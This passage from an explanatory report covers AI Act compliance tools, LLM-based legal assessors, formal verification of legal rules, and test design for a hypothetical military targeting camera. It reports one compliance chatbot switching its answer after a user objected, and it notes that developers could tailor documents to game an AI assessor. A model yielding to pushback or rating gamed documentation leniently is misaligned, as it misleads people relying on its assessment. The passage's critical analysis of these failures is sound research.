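Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, which newer ones have long since replaced. Their overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 out of 1. Every model scored 1 for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them, which mainly shows that the test was weak. They all scored 0 for traceability, because none had a built-in watermark to mark its text as machine-generated. COMPL-AI takes a simple average, so the perfect privacy scores raised the overall scores. A company cannot make up for failing one duty by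 meeting another, because it has to meet every duty that applies to its system.

In a footnote, Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software" and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. It also tests only the model, while many of the duties concern the whole system. For example, a shop could use a clear label above its chatbot to tell customers that they are talking to AI, even if the model sometimes claims to be human. A good COMPL-AI score shows that a model did well on particular public tests, which is useful when choosing between models, but it does not show that a product built on the model complies with the Act.

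The bank BNP Paribas uses COMPL-AI's requirements in a dashboard for staff who review AI systems before release. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was AI. An engineer had to search a 209-line log to find that the score came from only ten answers. The dashboard now lets reviewers open a score and see the answers behind it. It also sorts scores into bands, with cutoffs at 0.40 and 0.70. The paper calls these cutoffs policy choices and describes the scores as "technical proxies", not legal conclusions.

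### Compliance checkers

Small companies without lawyers can use compliance checkers. Most are websites where users answer questions about an AI system and get a report of the duties that apply. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026): eight questionnaires, two chatbots and two programs that analyse technical material, one of them COMPL-AI. They ran six scenarios through each questionnaire and collected 48 reports.

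| Scenario | Expected category |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Prohibited |
| Screening of job applications | High-risk |
| Customer service chatbot for an online shop | Transparency duties |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Separate duties for such models |
| Spam filter | Minimal risk |
| Model used only for research | Outside the Act |

The study gives examples of the tools disagreeing but does not calculate how often they agreed. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while another limited the ban to remote identification by law enforcement in public places, which is closer to the Act. Given the same prompt, one chatbot wrongly classified the system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk"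 after the user objected.

The checkers were better at classifying a system than at explaining the duties that follow. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the duties in Articles 9 to 15. None of the eight questionnaires covered the accuracy duty. Tao and colleagues suggest that classification needs only a few questions, while these duties require evidence about data, logs and testing.

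The reports were also hard to act on. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is appropriate when a checker lacks facts, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact or how it would change the answer. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "need", 168 contained no instruction. One required the user to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 without explaining how.

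None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent. An employer who described emotion recognition as "measuring engagement" might therefore receive a reassuring report about a prohibited system. Even a correct result proves only that the answers fit a category, and a high-risk system must still be brought into compliance.

### Language models as assessors

A more ambitious approach is to have a language model read a system's technical documentation and judge whether it meets the Act. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such judgements match those of legal experts. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, each concerning one article of the Act and many containing deliberate violations. Three members of a legally trained team of six rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely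 to comply) to 5 (very likely).

Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared their ratings with the median of the three expert ratings for each excerpt. Agreement ranged from 0.624 to 0.863, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, tended to be lenient, which is dangerous in an assessor. It rated 54% of excerpts more leniently than the median and only 2% more strictly.

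The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a similar scale. The models were compared with the experts' median rating, which removes much of the experts' disagreement, so the best model was not necessarily a better judge than the lawyers. For one excerpt about a credit-scoring system, the experts gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 matched the median perfectly, even though one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply. Two of the experts were also consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest, and leaving them out would have raised the agreement to 0.786.

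A high score on AIReg-Bench therefore shows that a model rates invented documents much as this group of experts did in 2025, before courts or official standards had clarified the duties. Newer models may score higher, but they would still be assessing only the document. If a company falsely claims that it tested its hiring software for bias, a model may give the excerpt a 5, as might a lawyer. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get a better rating from the model.

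### Requirements written for one system

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes TERE4AI, which works at an earlier stage by writing the requirements. A language model reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about the system, such as its purpose, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct the facts. A conventional program then uses them to determine the system's risk level, and the language model writes requirements that cite the relevant parts of the Act.

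In November 2026 the researchers ran the tool, with GPT-6 Astra as the language model, on a program that ranks job applicants and another that analyses medical scans. The tool generated 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics, none of them lawyers, rated a sample of 37 based on Articles 9 to 15.

| Criterion | Requirements rated highly by most experts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 37 of 37 |
| Complete | 37 of 37 |
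| Clear | 35 of 37 |
| Specific to the system | 36 of 37 |

Nearly every rating was a 4 or a 5, which shows that the experts found few serious faults. But they did not agree on which requirements deserved the 5s, and the agreement measure was slightly below zero for correctness and completeness. The ratings therefore cannot be used to tell the better requirements from the weaker ones. A sixth expert, who returned only part of the ratings, was more critical and gave 9 of 17 requirements low marks for clarity. The researchers decided to exclude this expert from the main results after they had received the ratings, although including those ratings would not have changed any majority.

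The researchers also asked another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to rate the sample. It agreed with the majority that all 37 requirements were correct and complete, and it matched the majority on clarity for 31 of them. A program that approved everything would have done equally well on correctness and completeness, and would have matched the majority on clarity for 35. The sample contains too few bad requirements to show whether the model can detect them.

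The tool also had little information about either program. Of the 44 facts it looks for, it found no value for 38 in the hiring program's documentation and 39 in the scan program's. It classified both programs as high-risk. All five experts agreed about the hiring program. Three agreed about the scan program, one considered it prohibited, and one could not tell. If the classification is wrong, the requirements that depend on it may not apply, even if the tool has written them well.

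The experts compared each requirement with the passages it cited. They did not check whether the tool had missed other relevant passages, and some noted that subjective wording made it unclear how to verify that a system met a requirement. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring program name files in its code, but no expert opened those files. High ratings therefore suggest that the requirements follow the cited text, but only tests of the program could show whether it meets them.

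## Writing legal rules in formal logic

Subjective wording troubled some of TERE4AI's experts. Engineers can avoid it by writing a requirement as a formal specification, in a logic whose symbols have exact meanings. Software can then find conflicts between requirements, and can sometimes prove that a program will never violate a given requirement.

### Obligation, permission and "always"

Most legal rules set out what people must do, must not do or may do. Deontic logic has symbols for these ideas, called obligation, prohibition and permission. To forbid an act is to oblige people not to do it, and the law permits whatever it does not forbid. The law can also permit an act without requiring it, as international humanitarian law does with some attacks on military objectives.

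Temporal logic describes the order and timing of events, using terms such as "always" and "within the last 30 seconds". The sentence "the van always stays at or below 50 km/h" is true or false of a whole trip, and a single reading of 51 makes it false. Engineers can check such a sentence against a log of the trip, so they often translate "must" as "always does". This translation leaves out the fact that a driver who has broken the speed limit still has a duty to obey it.

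For the cameras over the road, the armed force might write this requirement: "Always, if the system nominates a vehicle, it was confirmed military within the last 30 seconds and no doubt flag is set." Here a second camera confirms the vehicle, and the software sets a doubt flag when the view is poor or the cameras disagree. In symbols, for every vehicle v:

G ( nominated(v) → ( O[0,30] confirmed(v) ∧ ¬doubt(v) ) )

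G means "always", → means "if … then", O[0,30] means "at least once in the last 30 seconds", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The English sentence has more than one possible meaning. The formula requires the second camera to have labeled the vehicle military at some point in the last 30 seconds, but the lawyers may have meant that the vehicle must keep that label for the whole 30 seconds, which needs a different symbol. If the camera labels a vehicle military and then labels it a bus 15 seconds later, the formula still allows the nomination as long as the doubt flag stays off. Engineers must choose one meaning to write the formula, so they have to ask the lawyers which one they intended.

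Lawyers may not have to read logical symbols. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes FRET, a tool that automatically translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic.

### Checking every case

A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach, whereas tests cover only the situations that testers try. Suppose the nomination program stores three facts about each vehicle: the age of the last confirmation in whole seconds (0 to 30, or "older"), whether the doubt flag is on, and whether the program is nominating the vehicle. That makes 32 × 2 × 2 = 128 combinations. The model checker follows every possible step from the starting state and looks for a combination that breaks the formula. If it finds one, it lists the steps that led there.

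Model checking is a good way to find rare timing faults. For example, the program might read the doubt flag, see that it is off and prepare a nomination. A hundredth of a second later, the second camera loses sight of the vehicle and sets the flag, but the program nominates the vehicle anyway. Thousands of test runs might never produce that sequence, but the model checker would find it if the engineers' model includes the delay between reading the flag and nominating. Once the engineers have fixed the fault and the checker finds no others, they have proved that the modelled program never breaks the formula.

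A program that never nominates anything also satisfies the formula. The armed force therefore needs another requirement, such as that the program nominate every recently confirmed vehicle within five seconds unless the vehicle's doubt flag is on. Adding requirements makes it more likely that some of them conflict.

### Rules with exceptions

Lawyers often write a general rule and then add exceptions. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a language close to English for such rules. One rule requires a robot that helps patients dress to start within 10 minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. The exception protects the patient's privacy.

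Their tool translates the rules into logic and gives them to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a situation meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exists. The tool looks for four kinds of fault, which the following invented rules for the cameras illustrate:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, nothing the system does can obey every rule | It must alert the operator within 10 seconds of seeing a vehicle, but must not do so while the doubt flag is on. The flag stays on for 11 seconds |
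| Redundancy | Other rules already guarantee this one | One rule requires a confirmation within the last 60 seconds and another within the last 30 |
| Excessive restriction | The rules prevent the system from doing its job | Every nomination needs two cameras, but only one covers the road |
| Insufficiency | A known harm can occur even if the system obeys every rule | The rules protect ambulances only if the camera sees a red cross, and dust covers the cross |

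Earlier work compared rules in pairs, which can miss conflicts among three. Suppose a system must alert the operator by sound or on a screen, must make no sound at night, and must keep its screens dark at night. Any two of these rules are compatible, but no system can obey all three at night.

Lawyers, ethicists, psychologists, engineers and others applied the tool in nine case studies of systems including care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. Feng and colleagues report 62 faults among 233 rules. The tool identifies the rules that cause each fault and explains the problem without technical language.

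The solver can detect conflicts, but people still have to decide how to resolve them. For example, if a claustrophobic patient wants the curtains open while dressing, people must decide whether the patient's wish or the privacy rule should take priority. The solver can check whether the rules are sufficient to prevent a harm only if somebody has described that harm.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology applied logic to the law of war in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They called their design an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within its limits. The design sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls of the weapon, and it blocks attacks that break its constraints.

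Each constraint has a logical condition, an explanation for the operator and a label showing whether it forbids or requires lethal force. The record also gives the constraint's source and shows whether it is active. Constraints from the law of war go into long-term memory, and changing them requires special permission with two keys. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory. For each proposed attack, the governor then takes these steps:

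1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "target identified" and "target inside the permitted zone".
2. It blocks the attack if any active prohibition applies.
3. It blocks the attack if no active obligation requires it.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the least harmful combination likely to destroy the target, and blocks the attack if the harm is still too great.

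Step 3 makes the governor stricter than IHL, because it blocks attacks that the law permits but the mission does not require. Step 4 is much less strict. The governor compares the target's priority, from 1 to 5 (highest), with four categories of collateral damage. It accepts no damage at priority 1, up to "low" damage at priority 2, "medium" at priorities 3 and 4, and "high" at priority 5. Since "high" is the top category, no amount of collateral damage counts as excessive for a priority 5 target. The designers described these values as hypothetical.

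They demonstrated the governor in two simulated missions. In one, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the target was near a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the table listed low collateral damage as acceptable for that target.

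The demonstrations contain legal interpretations that are easy to overlook. The constraint on cultural property is described as a ban on attacking the property itself, but its logical condition blocks attacks on anything nearby. A nearby hospital did not block the attack on the convoy, provided the damage did not reach the hospital, so the governor was stricter about attacks near a cemetery than near a hospital.

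Both missions also began with a correctly identified enemy. The designers assumed that accurate recognition would eventually be possible. They planned to block targets identified with less than a set level of certainty, but a confident mistake would pass this check. The missions showed that the governor could apply its constraints to correct facts, but they did not test it on a civilian funeral that the sensors had mislabelled as a gathering of soldiers.

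### Formulas for targeting decisions

The 2022 position paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, sets out a later framework that connects the legal tests to the machine-learning components that supply their facts. The framework is based on the targeting cycle, the steps commanders follow from setting goals to assessing an attack's results.

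The framework has two parts. The cognitive part generates possible decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of using it. It predicts each decision's results and assigns numbers to the military advantage and the civilian harm. The reasoning part then applies tests for proportionality, the choice between targets, the minimisation of harm, treaty bans and the commander's goals. It keeps the decisions that pass every test and ranks them by military advantage. The cognitive part may use neural networks, but the legal tests are written as formulas so that people can inspect them.

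Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) developed the framework in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They added a module for distinction, which removes unlawful targets, but assumed it would work instead of building it. Each test has its own module, so a commander could delegate harm minimisation to the system and judge proportionality personally.

For proportionality, the 2022 paper divides expected harm by expected advantage and treats a decision as legal if the result is at most a limit, p. This is the same idea as the formula with the coefficient k, and p, like k, is given no value. To obtain the expected harm and advantage, the researchers suggest having people score possible outcomes and training a model on their scores.

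An advantage of writing formulas is that readers can try them on cases. Several of the published ones give results that the law does not support:

| Legal duty | Published formula | Problem case |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the less dangerous target when the advantages are similar | 2022: choose X if the advantages are similar and X is less harmful; otherwise choose Y | X offers much more advantage and less harm. The advantages are not similar, so the formula chooses Y |
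| The same duty | 2023: reject a target if another has exactly equal advantage and less harm | The advantages are 7.00 and 7.01, so this test accepts the more harmful target |
| Minimise civilian harm | 2022: choose the lowest ratio of harm to advantage | Four deaths for 10 units of advantage (0.40) beat three deaths for 7 units (0.43) |
| Avoid excessive harm | 2023: accept if advantage is at most p times the score for civilian well-being | With p at 1 and a civilian score of 10, an advantage of 8 passes but an advantage of 12 fails |

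The minimisation formula is partly defensible, because commanders need take only feasible precautions and may reject one that would sacrifice too much military advantage. The 2023 proportionality formula is backwards. If expected harm stays the same, an attack on a more valuable target should be easier to justify, but the formula makes it harder. It also accepts an attack with an advantage of 1 and a civilian score of 2. Because the civilian score rises as harm falls, those values could mean severe harm for almost no gain.

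This is probably a slip, since the 2022 version has the comparison the right way round. But a model checker would accept either version, so engineers who proved that a weapon obeyed the printed formula would have proved that it applied the proportionality rule in reverse.

The researchers have implemented only part of the framework. The 2022 position paper does not describe a working system. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a model for weighing harm against advantage in decision-support systems. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model. Zurek and colleagues also cite related experiments on some of their tests. They accept that the main difficulty is assigning values to harm and advantage, not comparing them.

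Other researchers doubt that the approach can capture proportionality at all. According to the Asser Institute (2023), Taylor Woodcock concluded that decision-support systems could not make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. Models have improved greatly since then, but Maathuis (2026) found that computational models for military decision support rarely address automated proportionality assessment.

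*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) identifies three broader difficulties for a machine that has to follow laws: the rules are of different kinds, the meanings of words vary, and applying the rules demands "global reasoning". Global reasoning is a particular problem for formulas. If the enemy commander announces a surrender by radio, attacking the convoy may become unlawful. A formula with no term for the announcement would still give the same answer, and engineers can add the term only once they know it is missing.

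### Road traffic rules

Researchers have had more success with traffic law. They have translated many individual rules into formal logic, although Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, considered it impossible at the time to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, describes temporal-logic versions of motorway rules from the German traffic code, including keeping a safe distance and overtaking only on the left. Other researchers have formalised rules for junctions and for ships at sea.

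"Safe distance" sounds as open-ended as many terms in IHL, but engineers can give it a physical meaning. A car is far enough behind another if it can stop without a collision when the car in front brakes as hard as possible. Suppose the car behind travels at 30 metres per second and the car in front at 20. Both can slow by 8 metres per second every second, and the car behind takes one second to react. The minimum distance is

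30 × 1 + 30² ÷ (2 × 8) − 20² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 61 metres.

The formula needs only speeds, a reaction time and braking strengths, all of which engineers can measure. Someone still has to decide whether to assume dry or icy roads, but the result is a distance in metres, whereas proportionality has no comparable unit.

Some temporal logics also measure how well a car complied. A car that was 4 metres beyond the minimum distance at its closest point has a margin of +4, and one that was 3 metres too close has a margin of −3. The survey calls this margin robustness. It helps developers find near misses that a pass-or-fail result would hide.

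*MakSafe* (2026) presents a framework for specifying safety rules for road vehicles and checking compliance with them. An earlier system, LawBreaker, specifies traffic laws and generates driving scenarios to look for violations. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

A car may also be unable to obey every rule at once. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks the rules by importance and looks for the path that breaks them least. "Lexicographic" means that a lower rule only decides between paths that do equally well on the higher ones, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying in lane, the car would cross a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist.

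Deciding which rules take priority is also a legal choice. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, because saving one person does not justify endangering another. A planner that ranked getting a dying passenger to hospital above the speed limit would break that law while following its specification.

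### The school bus

Suppose engineers have proved that the nomination program always obeys the formula for the cameras. One afternoon, the second camera mistakes an olive-green school bus for a troop carrier. The table compares nominating this bus with nominating a real troop carrier:

| | School bus | Troop carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Last label from the second camera | Military, 15 seconds ago | Military, 40 seconds ago |
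| Doubt flag | Off | Off |
| Would a nomination satisfy the formula? | Yes | No |

The program has worked as specified. The proof covers how it uses the labels, but not whether they are true. The word "confirmed" means something to people who read the formula, but the proof would still be valid if engineers replaced it everywhere with "P7". Naming it "second_camera_label_is_military" would at least remind the person approving the system that the program relies only on a label from the second camera.

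Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between engineers' models of the environment and the real world. Engineers may be able to prove that a program never nominates as a target a vehicle it has labelled civilian, but that proof would not protect children on a bus that the program had mislabelled. The proof may still help investigators after a strike on the bus, because they could look for the fault in the camera, the training data or the operator's check instead of in the program's decision rule. Fisher and colleagues similarly distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored from one that speeds because its software has decided that speeding is the safest option.

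Kwik and colleagues already propose treating the two problems separately, using statistics to check the components that predict and recognise, and formal and legal analysis to check the reasoning. This is sensible, but a system must pass both checks, because even a program with a flawless proof can fail if the camera often makes mistakes, as can a system with an excellent camera whose program ignores the doubt flag.

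### Monitors and proofs that allow for error

Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a program that compares a system's behaviour with its specification while the system operates. If the monitor reads the same labels as the nomination program, it will approve the bus. A monitor with independent information is more useful, because it could set the doubt flag if the vehicle has stopped at a school or if the cameras give different lengths for it.

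A monitor can also check the assumptions behind the system's approval. The cautious version of the software is expected to nominate about 17 vehicles a day on the invented road. If it has nominated 40 by noon, the traffic or the camera has probably changed, and the monitor could suspend nominations until someone investigates. This would limit the damage from a persistent fault but would not catch an isolated error, such as one mislabelled bus.

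*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a much broader run-time check. Its design links each AI system to a responsible person or organisation and evaluates legal clauses whenever the system acts, using the law in force at that moment. For military use, the mission plan would also become a machine-readable legal instrument. An armed force could then update the rules without retraining the software, but applying them would still require correct facts. The proposal lists a formal specification and empirical validation among its open questions.

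Another approach is to put a verified check around a component that nobody can fully verify. *SanDRA* (2025) does this for language models that make driving decisions, using reachability analysis to calculate the positions that vehicles could reach over the next few seconds. If a suggested lane change could lead to a collision, the car can reject it regardless of the model's explanation. The ethical governor similarly checks attacks that other software proposes. Both checks depend on sensors to detect what is nearby.

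Proofs can also account for sensor errors. If a car's sensor may misjudge the distance ahead by up to 2 metres, the controller can keep at least 63 metres away instead of 61. Provided the sensor stays within that limit, the proof holds for the real distance as well as the measured one. Engineers cannot add a similar margin for a wrong label, such as "military", because the error has no size, unlike an error in distance.

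They can instead prove a statement about probability. Suppose the chance that the cameras wrongly confirm any particular civilian vehicle is at most e. If the program nominates only confirmed vehicles, the chance that it nominates at least one of the day's 980 civilian vehicles is at most 980 × e. To guarantee a chance below 1% a day, e must be below about one in 98,000. At the cautious version's false alarm rate of one in 1,000, this calculation shows only that the chance is at most 98%, which is almost no guarantee.

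Requiring two cameras to agree can reduce wrong nominations, but how much depends on whether the cameras make the same mistakes. If the cameras see 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, each wrongly labels one in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one vehicle in a million. The chance of a wrong nomination is then about 0.1% a day. But two cameras running the same software may both mistake olive-green paint for a sign of military use. If half of the vehicles that fool one camera also fool the other, the pair will wrongly nominate about one civilian vehicle every two days. The mathematics is valid in both cases, so the armed force has to test its cameras on real vehicles to find out which case applies.

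## Designing the tests: scenarios, sample sizes and changed conditions

Only trials can show how often the cameras over the road mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. The armed force wants to know whether the software meets two requirements, a false alarm rate below 0.1% and a detection rate of at least 80%. To find out, it needs a test campaign, a planned series of trials with five steps:

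1. State the operating conditions.
2. Choose the scenarios.
3. Fix the pass criteria.
4. Run the trials.
5. Report the results with their uncertainty.

### Stating the operating conditions

Car engineers list the places, weather, times of day and traffic for which they designed a self-driving system. Leahy and colleagues want to extend this practice to other autonomous systems. Such a list also limits what the evidence can prove. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, conclude that an argument for trusting a system is useful only in its intended context, which includes the faults and threats that engineers assumed. For the cameras, the list might look like this:

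| Condition | Limit | How the operator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Sunrise to sunset | Clock |
| Visibility | At least 800 metres | A church tower 800 metres away is visible |
| Traffic | At least 2% military | Analysts identify a sample of vehicles by hand each week |
| Opponent | No recent use of decoys or disguised vehicles | Morning intelligence report |

The last column matters because a limit has no effect if nobody can check whether it is met. If the list required only "good visibility", one operator might switch the system off in light mist while another left it on in fog. Narrow conditions make testing cheaper because testers can skip the conditions that the list excludes, but the armed force must then do without the system whenever those conditions occur.

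A system can fail because it has left its listed operating conditions or because the list omitted something important. The operator can see fog and switch the system off. But if low sun on wet windscreens causes software errors and nobody listed it, the system will keep running.

### How many vehicles the test needs

Suppose the software's true false alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, so it just fails the requirement. The chance that it produces no false alarms on n independent civilian vehicles is 0.999ⁿ. For that chance to be no more than 5%,

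n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

A test on about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm shows with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. This means that software with a rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that software that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because if every company submitted bad software, all the software that passed would be bad.

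A single false alarm makes the software fail this test. The armed force can allow a few if it tests more vehicles:

| False alarms allowed | Civilian vehicles needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% | 99.9% |

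The shortest test costs the least to run, but 78% of the time it rejects software with half the permitted error rate. The cautious version of the camera software has a true error rate of about 0.1%, so it would pass any of these tests only about one time in 20. To pass reliably, a company needs software with an error rate far below the permitted one.

IHL does not specify a confidence level. At 99% instead of 95%, the test without false alarms would need about 4,600 vehicles. The official who chose the 0.1% limit, not the statistician, should decide whether the extra protection is worth the extra trials.

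Testing the detection rate takes far fewer trials because the requirement is less strict. If the software misses no more than 13 military vehicles in 100 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is at least 80%. Software with a true detection rate of 90% would pass about 88% of the time.

### What counts as one trial

The road carries 980 civilian vehicles a day, so 3,000 pass in just over three days. They count as 3,000 independent trials only if the result for one vehicle does not help predict the result for the next.

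Video can make a test sample look larger than it is. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second collects 250 of a vehicle that stays in view for ten seconds, so twelve vehicles produce 3,000 pictures. If the software labels all of them correctly, a developer might report 3,000 successes, but twelve vehicles without a false alarm are consistent with a true rate as high as 22%. If all 3,000 pictures show the same blue van, the developer learns little except that the software recognises that van.

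Counting each vehicle once per trip helps, but many drivers use the same road every day. Suppose 700 of the 980 civilian vehicles each day are regulars and the other 280 are new. Over three days, the cameras record 2,940 trips by only 1,540 different vehicles. If the test produces no false alarms, counting each vehicle once supports an upper limit of about 0.2% on the false-alarm rate, compared with 0.1% when counting every trip.

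Repeated trips do add some information, because the light and the camera angle change. Statisticians use a rough formula for this:

effective number of trials = total trips ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trips per vehicle. The correlation r is 0 if results from the same vehicle are no more alike than results from different vehicles, and 1 if they are always the same. With 300 vehicles, ten trips each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trips provide about as much information as 545 independent trips. Testers can estimate the correlation from a pilot study in which the system makes some errors. If they have seen no errors, it is safer to use the number of vehicles as the sample size.

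### What an average can hide

In a longer campaign, the software might produce 5 false alarms on 11,000 civilian vehicles and pass. But all five could have happened in heavy rain, when the testers filmed only 200 vehicles. The false alarm rate in rain would then be 2.5%, and on a rainy day the system would nominate about 25 civilian vehicles instead of one.

Location can also affect the error rate. If farmers in one district drive surplus army lorries, software that passed its tests on the main road may nominate them as targets every day. Testers therefore need separate results for any condition that could plausibly change the error rate.

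Adding conditions quickly increases the number of vehicles needed. Four kinds of weather, three districts and two levels of light make 24 combinations. At 3,000 civilian vehicles each, the campaign needs 72,000, or more than 73 days of the road's traffic. Even very good software would probably fail at least one test. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.01%, it would get through each test without a false alarm 74% of the time, but it would pass all 24 in fewer than one in a thousand campaigns.

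The armed force could run larger tests that allow a few errors, or test fewer combinations and exclude the rest from the operating conditions. If it has no evidence from heavy rain, for example, it can switch the system off when heavy rain starts. It should not assume that the dry-weather result also applies in heavy rain.

### Fixing the pass criteria before the trials

Testers can make bad software pass without falsifying any results. Software with an actual false alarm rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-vehicle test. If the company may repeat the test with new vehicles until the software passes, it has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, and the final report might describe only the successful one.

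Testers can also remove failures after the test. Suppose the software nominates a school bus, and an engineer then finds dust on the lens. Excluding the bus would bias the result, because nobody checked the lens for the 2,999 vehicles that the software labelled correctly. If dust is a reason to exclude a trial, testers should write that into the plan beforehand, and someone should check the lens before each trial.

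The plan also needs to define an error. The software might mistakenly nominate a van for two seconds and then withdraw the nomination, or nominate the same van three times. The legal risk depends on what the operator sees, so the armed force might count any mistaken nomination that appears on the operator's screen, however briefly, as an error. It could count three nominations of one passing van as one false alarm.

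Reports should include the numbers behind each percentage. A reader who sees only "false alarm rate: 0%" may conclude that the software never raises false alarms, so the report should instead say "no false alarms on 3,000 civilian vehicles, with a 95% upper limit of 0.1%".

### Choosing scenarios when nobody can list them all

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. These include weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and the behaviour of friendly forces, which together can produce "billions to trillions of combinations". Software engineers also use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's code that runs during a test, but a test could run every line of the camera software without including a bus.

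Testers cannot try every situation, so they need two kinds of sample. Vehicles drawn at random from real traffic show how often the software makes mistakes. Cases picked by lawyers and engineers show whether it fails in rare but serious situations, such as when an ambulance's red cross is covered in dust. Testers should report the two sets of results separately. If 3,000 ordinary vehicles cause no false alarms and 20 of 100 difficult cases do, the combined rate is about 0.6%, even though the separate rates are 0% and 20%.

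Hand-picked scenarios should come partly from the law. To test distinction, the team could choose pairs that look alike but differ in legal status, such as a bus carrying soldiers and the same bus carrying children. It could also include vehicles whose status changes during the trial, such as a lorry that unloads its shells and drives away empty.

Testers can also estimate how much they have left out, which a list of completed scenarios doesn't show. Suppose they sort 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles into kinds, and 30 of the kinds appear only once. A method developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next vehicle will be of a new kind as 30 ÷ 3,000, or 1%. On this road, that would be about ten vehicles a day. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort the vehicles, and it applies only while the traffic stays the same.

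### UNIDIR's scenario compendium

Military testers can start from the scenarios in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) wrote this compendium on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, the compendium contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Of these, 29 take place in a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, and the rest in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group.

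Each scenario has a narrative, a mission with its targets, and several ways an autonomous weapon might take part. It lists variables, such as the weather or the amount of civilian traffic, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. It ends with questions about IHL, which the compendium deliberately leaves unanswered. Users add their own weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement, and record these additions so that others can compare the results.

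The Land-102 scenario resembles the road example. A Beta supply convoy is travelling through farmland and villages in poor light. It includes two military cargo trucks, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One commercial vehicle is carrying special munitions or parts for air defences, but Alpha does not know which. Civilian vehicles are using the same road, and Alpha's sensors keep losing track of the convoy. Alpha wants to attack at a canal bridge before the convoy reaches a more populated area, and thicker cloud will make its sensors less reliable within the hour. Alpha's forces may attack only vehicles they have positively identified as military objectives.

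The scenario has seven variables, including these three:

| Variable | Favourable | Adverse | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling vehicles apart | Armoured escorts look clearly different from civilian vehicles | Military trucks resemble commercial lorries | Signals suggest a military load but do not prove it |
| Civilian traffic | Light | Civilian vehicles are mixed in with the convoy and near the bridge | Traffic changes unpredictably |
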